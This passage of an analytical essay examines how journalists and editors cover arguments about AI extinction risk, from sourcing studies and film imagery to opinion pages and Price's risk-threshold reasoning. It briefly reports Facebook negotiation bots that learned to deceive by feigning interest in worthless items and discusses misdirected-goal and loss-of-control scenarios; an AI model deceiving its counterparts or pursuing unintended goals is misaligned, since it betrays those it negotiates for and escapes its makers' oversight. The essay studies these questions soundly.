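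The German figures also suggest that a warning can change whom newspapers quote. In the first months the newspapers mostly quoted people who used ChatGPT or felt its effects. In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In April developers made up 35% of the speakers and moral experts 18%, while users and people affected had fallen to 15%. Lüders and colleagues think the letter may explain the shift, but they cannot rule out other causes. Their figures also don't show how often the newspapers quoted people whom AI had harmed, because the category of users and people affected includes both a manager who enjoys writing emails with ChatGPT and a translator who has lost her clients.

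*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found much more lopsided sourcing in the *New York Times*. In a sample of the paper's articles from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry, while civil society organisations supplied 3.5% of the people mentioned. Barakat also noticed that reporters called people from companies "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". One article reported a joint warning from civil society groups and academics without naming any of them.

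Barakat works for a firm that campaigns on the politics of technology, and she doesn't give the number of articles. One of her examples is a report on a lawsuit that the social media company X brought against a group studying hate speech, which has little to do with AI. Articles about technology companies tend to quote people who work there, so her 67% is weak evidence that industry's share doubled after 2018. The point about labels doesn't depend on that figure, because a reader who sees "outside expert" will assume that the real experts work in the industry.

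The 2018 pattern only partly held. Company people were still the largest group of sources, or tied for it, in both later studies, but their lead over academics had disappeared in the German press. Nobody has repeated the British study with the same outlets and definitions, so the difference could come from the country or the topic as easily as from the passage of time. Coverage in Canada looks more like Britain's did. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, quotes a Canadian report that found "very few critical voices" in the country's established media.

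In the first half of 2026, Altman and Musk still dominated media attention to AI leaders, according to the media-monitoring company CARMA. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, became much more visible after his company clashed with the American government over export controls and military AI. Anthropic had talked about safety for years, but CARMA's analysts think the message got through only once there was a conflict to report.

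### Does a famous name mislead readers?

At the end of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, Musk told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI was like "a magic genie" and that stories about genies usually end badly. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, objected in a BBC interview that Musk was not an AI scientist, according to Newsio's *DeepMind co-founder chides Elon over UK AI summit comments* (2023). Suleyman was running his own AI company by then, so he was not neutral.

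Critics of quoting celebrities say that readers mistake fame for knowledge. Hawking's reputation came from his work on black holes, which gave him no special insight into how machines acquire goals. Readers may also assume that famous people speak for the field. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most of the nearly 4,000 AI researchers in a survey were not preoccupied with an apocalypse. This suggests that readers who know the field only through celebrities would misjudge what researchers worry about. It doesn't show that the warnings were wrong, because a researcher can think extinction is possible without being preoccupied by it.

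An editor could reply that reputation is the best guide available. She can't check the argument herself, the specialists disagree, and picking one whose view she likes would only hide her ignorance. A famous scientist has a reputation to lose and has presumably talked to people who know more. It is also not obvious who the specialists are, because nobody has a record of correct predictions about whether AI will cause human extinction. An engineer who trains language models may never have thought about loss of control. Philosophers did much of the work on the argument, and two of them were among the twelve academics whom the press mentioned most, according to the 2019 study. Some famous people are also experts, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and began to warn about AI, and who had done some of the research behind modern systems.

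The reply justifies reporting a famous person's warning, but it is a poor excuse for leaving out the reasons behind it, because an editor who cannot judge an argument can still print it and let readers try. The reply also depends on reporters choosing people whose reputations reflect what they know. The lack of a link between citations and news mentions is evidence against that, although citations are only a rough measure of expertise and hardly measure understanding of AI risk at all.

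The reply also fits the best-known case badly. When The Independent put Hawking's name in its headline in 2014, Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, had signed the same article. The editor could have included both a respectable name and a knowledgeable one by adding a few words.

### Company heads as sources

Reporters can hardly do without the heads of AI companies as sources, because they know things professors don't, such as how an unreleased model behaved in tests and how much computing power the company will buy next year. But these executives profit if the public thinks AI is powerful and may lose money if the public wants it restricted, so reporters can't take them at their word.

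A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real. In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous. A chief executive would have a 60% chance of warning about the system if it were dangerous and a 50% chance if it weren't, because warnings also make a product sound impressive. After hearing the warning, the reader should raise the estimate only to about 12%. If the warning came instead from someone with a 60% chance of giving it if the system were dangerous and a 10% chance if it weren't, the estimate should rise to 40%. If ten newspapers quote the same chief executive, the estimate should still be about 12%.

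It is hard to know whether a company head who warns about AI is speaking against his own interest. A warning might frighten customers and invite regulation, but it might also attract investors or help the company shape the rules. People who distrust the industry can explain reassurance and alarm equally well by self-interest, so that explanation doesn't help in deciding which statements to believe. Reporters do better to ask whether anyone outside the company can check the claim. An outsider could in principle repeat a test of an existing model, but could not check a chief executive's hunch about the next decade.

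Three journalists discussed such problems in Oxford on 17 March 2026, on a panel called *The AI Stories We Tell—and the Ones We Don't* (Pulitzer Center, 2026). According to the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026), Joanna Kao, who edits AI reporting at the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supports journalism, said that much of the coverage consists of "big tech narratives" that make AI seem scary and complicated. She thought this intimidates people out of asking how the technology works. Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, said that jargon and mystification serve the companies' interests and deter journalists who are new to the subject.

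In 2018 researchers accused the press of repeating the industry's promises, and Kao now described frightening stories as the industry's narratives too. She may be right about some of them, but the argument about AI danger is older than the companies that now repeat it, and a warning can suit a company and still be correct. Her point about intimidation is more convincing, because a reporter who thinks AI is too difficult to understand will rely more on the people who build it. Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam who spoke later the same day, complained that AI companies have the authority to decide what counts as a risk, while the communities concerned have no role.

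Akshat Rathi, a climate reporter at Bloomberg, said that a lot of AI coverage names no experts, which he called "a real red flag". The German study gives this some support, since about a quarter of its articles quoted nobody on the technology. Rathi also drew a lesson from climate reporting, where journalists covered technology companies' promises to reach net zero emissions by 2030, and the companies have since retreated from them.

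Kao recommended working with academics and think tanks to make up for how little the companies disclose, and checking whether the claims in old announcements came true. Reporters could check warnings the same way if the speaker had named a date and a result, but a warning like "AI could end the human race" includes neither.

McIntyre goes to the lowest-paid workers in the industry, such as data labelers and content moderators. Other reporters often forget them, she said, and they may be more willing to talk than their better-paid colleagues. They can describe what goes into a system and how the work affects them, though they are unlikely to know what the company plans to build next. Finding them takes a lot of work, and a reporter on a tight deadline will probably call someone who has answered before.

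## Headlines, pictures and film references

After a reporter sends in an article, other people add the parts most readers see first. At a newspaper, a copy editor writes the headline to fit the space and catch readers' attention. A website's editor may write it to attract clicks, and change it if too few people click. A picture editor looks for an illustration, often in a library of stock images. A comparison with a film can come from any of them, or from a source who wants to be quoted.

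Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, cite earlier research that describes headlines as shortcuts to an article, which editors use to attract attention even at the risk of misleading people about the text. Pictures also have to attract attention, but AI is hard to illustrate. A language model looks like a building full of computers or a box of text on a screen, while the killer robot from the *Terminator* films is recognisable even in a very small picture.

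### What happens to the argument

In Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, the danger comes from a goal that the makers never intended, but headlines, pictures and film references usually show a machine that has turned against people. After the release of ChatGPT, the Columbia Journalism Review collected "hyperbolic headlines", including one that quoted Microsoft's Bing chatbot as saying "I Want to Be Alive", with a devil emoji. Portraying the machine as malicious gives readers the wrong test for danger, because people who think the problem is hatred will look for signs that a machine has feelings and stop worrying if they find none.

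Headlines, pictures and film references also make software look like a robot. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 about the stories people tell about AI. When discussing robots, the interviewees mentioned *The Terminator* most often, then HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. One expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator", because turning everything into robots would be hard and pointless. A robot is in one place, so people can run away from it or switch it off, while a program can run in many places at once. Several interviewees added that these films often don't show the programmers and operators. A reader who pictures the Terminator is unlikely to think about the company that built the software.

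Headlines also present an uncertain future as an imminent event. Carlsmith's argument is a chain of premises, any of which might fail, and it does not set a date. Headlines tend to use the present tense, as in the *Telegraph*'s "AI threatens 'significant harm', admits chatbot boss" from 2023. Headlines about the open letter of January 2015 had already presented a request for research as a defence of mankind.

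### The chatbots that invented a language

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, June 2017) describes how researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory taught chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own private values for the objects, and both got zero points if they failed to agree. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Then one bot practised against another and received a reward for good deals. When both bots kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language, so the researchers stopped updating one of them and kept mixing in human examples. The paper covers this technical detail in a few sentences.

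WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017) reports a mundane cause for the drift. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, had told a design website that the program contained no reward for speaking the way a normal person would. The bots earned points for deals, and "I can can I I everything else" could get a deal as well as a proper sentence. This is a small, harmless case of rewarding a stand-in, the third step in Carlsmith's argument.

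The paper also reported behaviour more relevant to AI danger. Some bots pretended to want an object that was worthless to them so they could later give it up as a concession. Nobody had designed this, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive". The news agency AFP mentioned the trick in its 14 June report, headlined *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017).

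Over the next six weeks, the focus of the headlines moved from the bargaining to the language. The phrase "own language" came from Facebook, whose blog post *Deal or no deal* said that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". On 19 June, The Next Web's *Facebook’s AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) qualified its headline in the text with the words "well, kinda". In July, a headline on the design website Co.Design asked whether "we" should stop AI from inventing languages humans can't understand, according to the timeline in BOOM's *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI after bots invent own language unfolded*.

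At the end of July, news coverage began to portray Facebook's bots as rebels. The *Telegraph*'s headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". McKay (2017), in *Negotiating chatbots fool users, invent language, raise fears of AI*, found one website reporting that engineers had panicked and pulled the plug, and another asking whether humans had just created Frankenstein. In India, NDTV's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* said that the new language "defied the provided codes". The BBC's Chris Baraniuk noted in *The 'creepy Facebook AI' story that captivated the media* that *The Sun* had added pictures of "scary-looking androids".

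Most of this was wrong. The "robots" were software, nobody had panicked, and the bots could hardly have defied an instruction to use English, because the researchers had given them no reason to stick to it. "Shut down" is more debatable. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and distinguished between changing the parameters of an experiment and unplugging an AI. But Mark Wilson, who wrote the Co.Design article, told BOOM that reprogramming the bots had probably meant shutting them down briefly. Almost every word of the *Telegraph*'s headline could therefore be defended, except "robots". The headline misleads mainly through the word "after", which suggests that engineers shut the bots down out of fear. The researchers changed the bots because they wanted them to talk to people, and a private shorthand was useless for that.

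The Hindu printed the story in one section and rejected it in another. Its readers' editor wrote that the Metroplus section ran an agency report on 1 August because Elon Musk and Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had just quarrelled in public about AI. The editors of the main section looked for the primary source, a check that required no understanding of machine learning, and found that the agency was only repeating a report on an American website. They dropped the story, and corrections began to appear within 12 hours.

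Despite the corrections, people on social media were still sharing the story as a recent event four years later, when Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) debunked it.

Early in 2026, similar headlines appeared about Moltbook, a social network on which only AI programs could post. One science website reported a threatened "total purge" of humanity, and a technology site wrote that an AI was calling on others to invent a secret language. Batra told Kahn he felt he was watching the "same movie play out over and over again" (*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, 2026). He thought the programs were probably repeating the 2017 coverage and the large amount of science fiction in their training data. A researcher who traced three viral screenshots found that two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third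 showed a post that did not exist.

Kahn still saw risks in Moltbook. The programs could act on their users' computers, so one that only imitated a plot might still do damage, and a security firm found 1.5 million exposed access keys. An accurate story would still have been alarming, but mostly because of those keys. Kahn also thought that future systems trained to cooperate might well develop signals that people could not follow.

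### When the distortion makes the worry look silly

In April 2016 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit behind the 2015 letter, attacked two articles in the online magazine *Slate*. *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (Conn, 2016) reports that one of them, by Adam Elkus, argued that teaching human values to a machine would be difficult because societies disagree about values. Conn thought this reasonable, but objected that Elkus had relied on a single interview with Stuart Russell and then criticised Russell for overlooking the problem. Russell had listed it among the "obvious difficulties" in a talk that January. Elkus also advised Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, to "brush up on his A.I. History".

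Conn was not neutral, since Russell sat on FLI's advisory board, and her charge that Elkus "essentially fabricates" Russell's position is stronger than her evidence. Elkus may not have known about the talk. But she was right about Russell's views. Her account of the effect is less convincing. She says that such articles increase fear of AI by making a leading safety researcher look incompetent, but readers seem more likely to conclude that the worry is naive and stop thinking about it. Her other prediction, that bad press makes it harder to raise money for research, is more consistent with that reaction.

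The second *Slate* article, by Michael Chorost, shows that the idea of a malicious machine can also reassure people. Chorost argued that an AI without feelings could not want anything, and so could not act against humanity. Conn answered that Microsoft Office marks misspelled words without wanting anyone to spell properly. Chorost and the writers of frightening headlines both assumed that a machine must have something like emotions before it can be dangerous. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on that assumption.

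Two days after Elkus's article, *Slate* published an interview with Russell that Conn thought did a reasonable job. In this case the distortion was in the text of Elkus's article, so a better headline or picture would not have removed it.

### A count of British headlines

Roe and Perkins collected 671 headlines about ChatGPT or AI from British news outlets between January and May 2023 and sorted them by theme. The largest group, with 248 headlines (37%), was "impending danger". Another 26% explained a product or the technology, 13% described something useful that AI could do, and 11% described misuse or failures. The number of headlines per month rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. The danger theme accounted for half of the *Daily Star*'s headlines and 47% of those in *The Times*, so it was not confined to tabloids, and the researchers saw little difference between left-leaning and right-leaning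 outlets.

The 37% includes headlines about immediate harms, so it is not a count of extinction warnings. One of the three examples given for the theme is "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk". The other two quote warnings by Musk and by the head of OpenAI, so they may be accurate reports of what a famous person said. Roe and Perkins found that danger was the most common theme in headlines that spring, and they call the coverage sensationalised. But they did not compare the headlines with the articles underneath, so their study cannot show that headline writers made the stories more frightening than the reporters had.

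Critics can also be too quick to call a sentence sensational just because it is about extinction. Techdirt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (2023) mocks a *Time* cover story for writing that future AIs could "potentially wipe out humanity" if they became able to improve themselves rapidly without human guidance. The *Time* sentence is hedged with "could" and "potentially", and its "if" states a condition from the real argument.

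In *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) compared how the news framed different technologies and found a "Human-Like" frame that was particular to generative AI, which can converse with its users. News about big data had a frame called "Vast".

### Testing the Terminator

Editors choose pictures to attract readers, while critics worry that the pictures change what readers think. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested this with a survey experiment in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021). In March 2020, they randomly divided 1,936 American adults into groups that saw different material and then answered the same questions. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some then read that AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some that it will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity", some both statements, and some neither.

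The researchers also assigned the pictures at random. Each participant saw either no picture or pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two friendly household robots, or a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Combining the four texts with the four picture options made 16 groups. Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly in favour).

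| Text | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Hopeful | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Frightening | 2.41 |

The only statistically significant difference was between people who read the hopeful text and people who read the frightening one, and it was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the hopeful text would be more favourable than a randomly chosen reader of the frightening text about 55% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no text.

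The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they did have one in combination with the text, which was also small. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful text with the voice assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the frightening text with the killer robots. Comparing the highest and lowest of 16 groups makes the difference look bigger than it is, but these are also the two groups in which text and pictures most clearly matched in tone, so the result is unlikely to be pure chance.

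This is weak evidence that robot pictures frighten people who would otherwise be calm, but it isn't strong evidence that the pictures are harmless. Participants read one or two sentences once, whereas newspaper readers may see such pictures for years. The definition that everyone read also mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves", so even the group given no further text had read a little science fiction. The questions were about support for AI, which people can withhold without believing that AI will cause human extinction.

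Pictures seem to affect opinion more in other kinds of news. Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues found in *A Clearer Picture* that images from war reporting, shown alone, influenced opinions more than text did. This may be because a war photograph shows a real event, while readers know the Terminator is fictional. Few researchers have studied any of this. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, of which 12.4% used survey experiments, on any subject, and 3.2% analysed news media.

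### The case for films

Journalists can reasonably defend mentioning films on the grounds that a 600-word article has to start from something readers know, and most readers know what the Terminator is but have never heard of instrumental convergence. Even the people who corrected the chatbot story relied on film references. McKay called the headlines "Skynet-esque", after the computer network that attacks humanity in *The Terminator*, and WTOP asked readers to hold off on comparisons with *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

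A film reference may also bring in readers who would skip an article about reward functions. The experiment by Bingaman and colleagues cannot test this, because they paid participants three dollars to complete the survey, and the participants did not choose what to read. A picture that changes no opinions could still increase an article's readership, and some of the added readers might read as far as the argument.

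The academics Chubb and colleagues interviewed were much less forgiving. They agreed that stories about AI swing unhelpfully between presenting it as a threat and as a miracle cure, and many thought that films distract the public from what AI can do now. One suggested replacing "AI" with "software" in any story and checking whether it still makes sense. Others wanted stories about AI's small practical benefits in factories, farms and postal sorting, which storytellers seldom cover. One wondered how people would feel about AI if their first AI story had been *WALL-E*, about a robot that cleans up after humanity.

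These are experts' opinions about stories, and Chubb and colleagues point out that they did not examine the stories themselves. The interviews took place more than two years before ChatGPT, when most of the interviewees regarded superintelligence as a subject for fiction. Anyone who holds that view will think films about superintelligence are a distraction, but interviews with academics can't show whether the films do distract the public.

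Plain explanations of AI may be able to replace film references. In tests for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the two best short definitions of AI helped people understand that it detects patterns in data and made them focus less on the idea that it is conscious. But only 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed.

Some films also explain the danger better than others. One of the computer scientists in the interview study described HAL's killing of the crew in *2001* as "an error of specification", because the system put the mission above the crew's lives. HAL kills because its goal is misdirected, and it has neither hatred nor a humanoid body. A reporter who compares an AI to HAL could add "which put the mission above the crew" to show readers how a misdirected goal leads to harm, which a Terminator reference leaves out.

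## What opinion editors and editorial boards accept or dismiss

Opinion editors accept or refuse whole arguments, whereas a reporter can print one sentence of a warning and leave out the reasons for it. An editorial board, which writes the unsigned articles that give a publication's own view, can also tell readers to disregard an argument. The selection of arguments is therefore easiest to see on the opinion pages, although editors leave almost no public record of the articles they turn down.

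David Manning White could study the wire editor he called Mr. Gates because the editor kept his rejected dispatches for a week. Nobody seems to have published a similar record for opinion articles about AI. Without one, equal numbers of printed articles can hide unequal acceptance rates. Suppose a newspaper prints ten articles that warn of extinction and ten that call such warnings a distraction. If it received 200 of the first kind and 20 of the second, it accepted 5% of the warnings and 50% of the replies. Authors sometimes report rejections, probably most often when they feel wronged. Editors also commission articles, and an editor who never asks anyone to write about a subject may have nothing to reject. Any account of how editors choose opinion articles about AI therefore relies on what they printed and what authors chose to report.

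### From TIME to the White House

In March 2023, while the open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI training was in the news, TIME published a far more drastic proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to track every graphics chip sold and to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

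An editor could have found several reasons to refuse this article. But the letter gave it a news peg, and it offered conflict because someone even more worried than the signatories was attacking the letter. Business Insider then reported on the article as news. An extreme conclusion evidently does not keep an article out of a mainstream magazine, and it may help the article get in.

One member of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many people worry about AI, reported showing the TIME article to four friends outside the field. One friend found it hard to understand why an AI would want to kill everyone, but was willing to take the experts' word for it. Another called the article overwrought and said the argument had missing links. Four friends are too few to show how TIME's readers reacted, but news reports usually leave out the same step that the first friend found hard to understand.

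The article came up at a White House briefing on 30 March. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Peter Doocy of Fox News first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the open letter proposed. He then said that an expert had predicted that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". People in the room laughed, and Jean-Pierre praised his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She answered that the government had a comprehensive process in place, and referred to a blueprint on safety and civil rights from the previous October. Doocy next asked whether the president was worried that AI could become self-aware, which the argument for AI danger does not require. The next reporter introduced a question about an American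 held by Russia as "a little more serious topic".

Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes the sentence Doocy had drawn on. Yudkowsky had written that many researchers, himself among them, thought this the likeliest outcome if anyone built an AI of superhuman intelligence in conditions at all like today's. Doocy kept six words of it. He didn't distort them, since Yudkowsky also wrote that everyone would die "if we go ahead on this". But six words without a reason gave the press secretary nothing to answer, and the laughter became the story. The Independent's report on 1 April was Asher (2023), *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means...*

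Two months later, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When a reporter asked Jean-Pierre about it, she said the country had to reduce AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. It contained no more reasoning than Doocy's question had, so her reply was probably more sober partly because of who had signed the statement.

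### Two dismissals in the summer of 2023

In late June 2023 the science journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. The editors wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. They also wanted meetings such as the coming British summit to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that the editorial had dismissed the danger "pretty summarily, without engagement".

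*Nature* had once taken the other side. In 2016 an American think tank that promotes technological innovation gave Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking a mock "Luddite award" for alarmism. BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* reports that *Nature* responded with an editorial defending their "legitimate concerns". Outsiders can only guess why the journal's position changed, but one possible reason is that the warnings had gained new backers. Technology enthusiasts mocked the warnings in 2016, but by 2023 the heads of AI companies were giving them too. Distrust of the industry could therefore explain both editorials.

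A week after *Nature*'s editorial, the *Washington Post* published "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse". It was a news report, but it also dismissed the argument, calling extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk" that came from "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture" and quoting critics who said the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research".

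Any extinction is hypothetical until it happens, so the first phrase is little evidence of how likely it is. The second is fair as history. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, describes Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, in which a superintelligence told to make as many paper clips as possible turns all available matter, including people, into paper clips. O'Connell spent months with Bostrom's circle a decade ago and never believed the argument, but he writes that its proponents are no longer "remotely fringe". They were already not fringe by July 2023, when the signatories of the one-sentence statement included the two most cited computer scientists in the world. Where an argument started also doesn't show whether it is correct. Even people who give the warnings use the comparison with religion. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*,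 sets out the dangers of AI and also objects to thinking about them "in a quasi-religious way".

Two Cambridge-linked academics answered *Nature* within a month. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) asked the journal to reconsider. Huw Price, a philosopher, had been academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Matthew Connelly, a historian, was running it. They had a stake in the dispute, because the centre existed to study the kind of risk that *Nature* wanted people to stop discussing. That October *Nature* printed their letter, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (Price and Connelly, 2023), on part of a page, much as *MIT Technology Review* had once printed a reply to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. The full argument appeared in a different journal the following May. Price does not say whether *Nature* refused anything longer,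 and letters pages are short anyway. But as often happens in news reporting, *Nature*'s own readers got only a brief version of the objection.

### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues roughly as follows:

1. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.
2. Human extinction would be about as bad as a failure can get.
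3. So people can safely ignore the risk of extinction from AI only if it is extremely unlikely.
4. Some of the field's leading scientists think it is a serious possibility. One is Stuart Russell, whom the BBC chose to give its Reith Lectures in 2021.
5. Anyone who tells the public to disregard these scientists therefore needs very strong evidence against them.
6. *Nature*'s editors had not assembled a comparable body of expertise, and could not have been certain enough.

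He concludes that calling the concern fearmongering was "little short of reckless". He says his argument is about what it takes to dismiss the concern, and that he is not taking a side on whether AI will cause extinction.

The first premise follows from a standard rule for decisions under risk. Suppose a failure has probability *p* and would cost *L*, and a precaution that prevents it costs *C*. On average the precaution saves *p* × *L*, so it is worth taking when that exceeds *C*, or in other words when

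*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) gives the example of a chatbot with a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice. If the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. If a doctor could check each answer for $100, the check would be worth paying for at any risk above 100 ÷ 500,000, or 1 in 5,000. The chatbot's risk is fifty times higher, so the clinic should pay the doctor.

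Valuing each of 8 billion lives at an invented $1 million, and ignoring future generations, makes *L* $8,000 trillion for extinction. A research programme that cost $8 billion and prevented extinction would be worth paying for if the danger were greater than one in a million. A worldwide shutdown of AI that cost $80 trillion in lost growth would need a danger above 1%. The rule therefore supports Price, who wants people to take the risk seriously, much more than Yudkowsky, whose proposals could also start a war. These thresholds apply only if the precaution removes all of the danger. If it removes a tenth, the threshold is ten times higher, and one more opinion article presumably removes far less than that.

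Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts for the booster rockets, argued for hours that the weather was too cold for the rubber seals. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch—next April?" Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, the seals failed, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price admits that the parallel is imperfect, because the engineers had designed the part they were worried about, and advanced AI was not as imminent as the launch. NASA also had people whose job was to weigh such a warning, but he argues that nobody had that job for AI, so influential institutions such as *Nature* had to take on some of the responsibility.

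He thinks AI should meet a much stricter safety standard than the shuttle, and suggests using commercial aviation's. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers that rate as "a very crude upper bound" on an acceptable risk of extinction.

The comparison with plane crashes illustrates the idea, but no one could enforce it as a limit. Investigators can count crashes because planes fly every day. Human extinction can happen only once, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would show the risk from AI, or from most other powerful technologies, to be below one in 10 million.

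Price considers the objection that the shuttle engineers had data, while nobody has measured the chance that AI will cause extinction. He replies that the difference is one of degree, since there had been no large statistical trials of the shuttle either. He adds that people who manage risks routinely work with imprecise and disputed estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice.

Price is right that nobody needs the exact probability to judge that it exceeds a threshold. But they do need some reason to think so, and experiments on existing systems can't supply it alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that research on badly specified goals can establish a particular kind of failure but not, by itself, a probability of extinction. Price bases his probability almost entirely on expert opinion. He acknowledges "major figures on both sides" but thinks a divided field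 is enough to meet a low threshold.

His other objection is called Pascal's mugging, after a story by Bostrom in which an unarmed mugger promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal a fantastic reward tomorrow in return for his wallet today. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying, but the mugger can always name a reward big enough to outweigh his doubt. By the same reasoning, a principle that takes tiny probabilities of huge losses seriously might forbid almost anything. Price calls this a reasonable point and says people will have to rely on experts to tell serious warnings from absurd ones. He doesn't think it matters for AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

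The survey he cites for this asked people who already worked on long-term AI risk, and who are unlikely to have chosen that work if they thought the risk was negligible. The reply also makes his principle less important than he suggests. People can see that a 10% chance of extinction matters without the principle, and if the chance is one in 10 million, Pascal's mugging is a real problem again. The principle is most useful to someone who thinks the chance is about one in a thousand and therefore safe to ignore.

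### Why an editor might still say no

Opinion editors have a good reason to give space to harms that have already happened, because those harms are certain. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made this case in *Scientific American* in August 2023, listing wrongful arrests, growing surveillance and deepfake pornography among the dangers of products already on the market. That May, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter, both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had complained that Geoffrey Hinton's warning evoked science-fiction films, although experts had spent years describing risks that were "real and here now" (Mittelstadt and Wachter 2023). An article on wrongful arrests can also name the software, the police force and the person who went to jail, and readers can demand that the police stop using the software.

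*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) adds that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. The pandemic was not over, and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. The article argues that if the company heads who signed the one-sentence statement believed their current or next systems might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. This charge of inconsistency is fair to the executives but doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who had demanded in TIME that they do so.

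*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a related case, the "argument from human frailty". On this view, AI is seriously dangerous only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness or believing the hype, and present problems are more likely to worsen slowly than machines are to take over. Someone could accept this argument and still worry about losing control of AI, because these failings include failing to give a system the right values. Joe Carlsmith's argument for AI danger also includes a step in which the makers misjudge what they have built.

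All of these are arguments that immediate harms matter more. People who make the distraction claim also argue that attention to extinction takes attention away from those harms. If they are right, *C* in the rule above is larger than it looks, because the harm done by a warning includes leaving readers unaware of a wrongful arrest. The ethicists described in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* blame both the technology leaders who predict disaster and the reporters who invite them to do so.

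Price and Connelly thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Brauner and Chan (2023) made a similar reply in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, which TIME published five months after Yudkowsky's article. The two concerns may also be connected. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argue that decisions made about AI now could constrain later ones. These arguments work well for governments, which can regulate biased hiring programs and dangerous experiments in the same year, but they are less helpful to an editor with room for one article. Researchers have tested whether warnings displace other news or readers' other worries.

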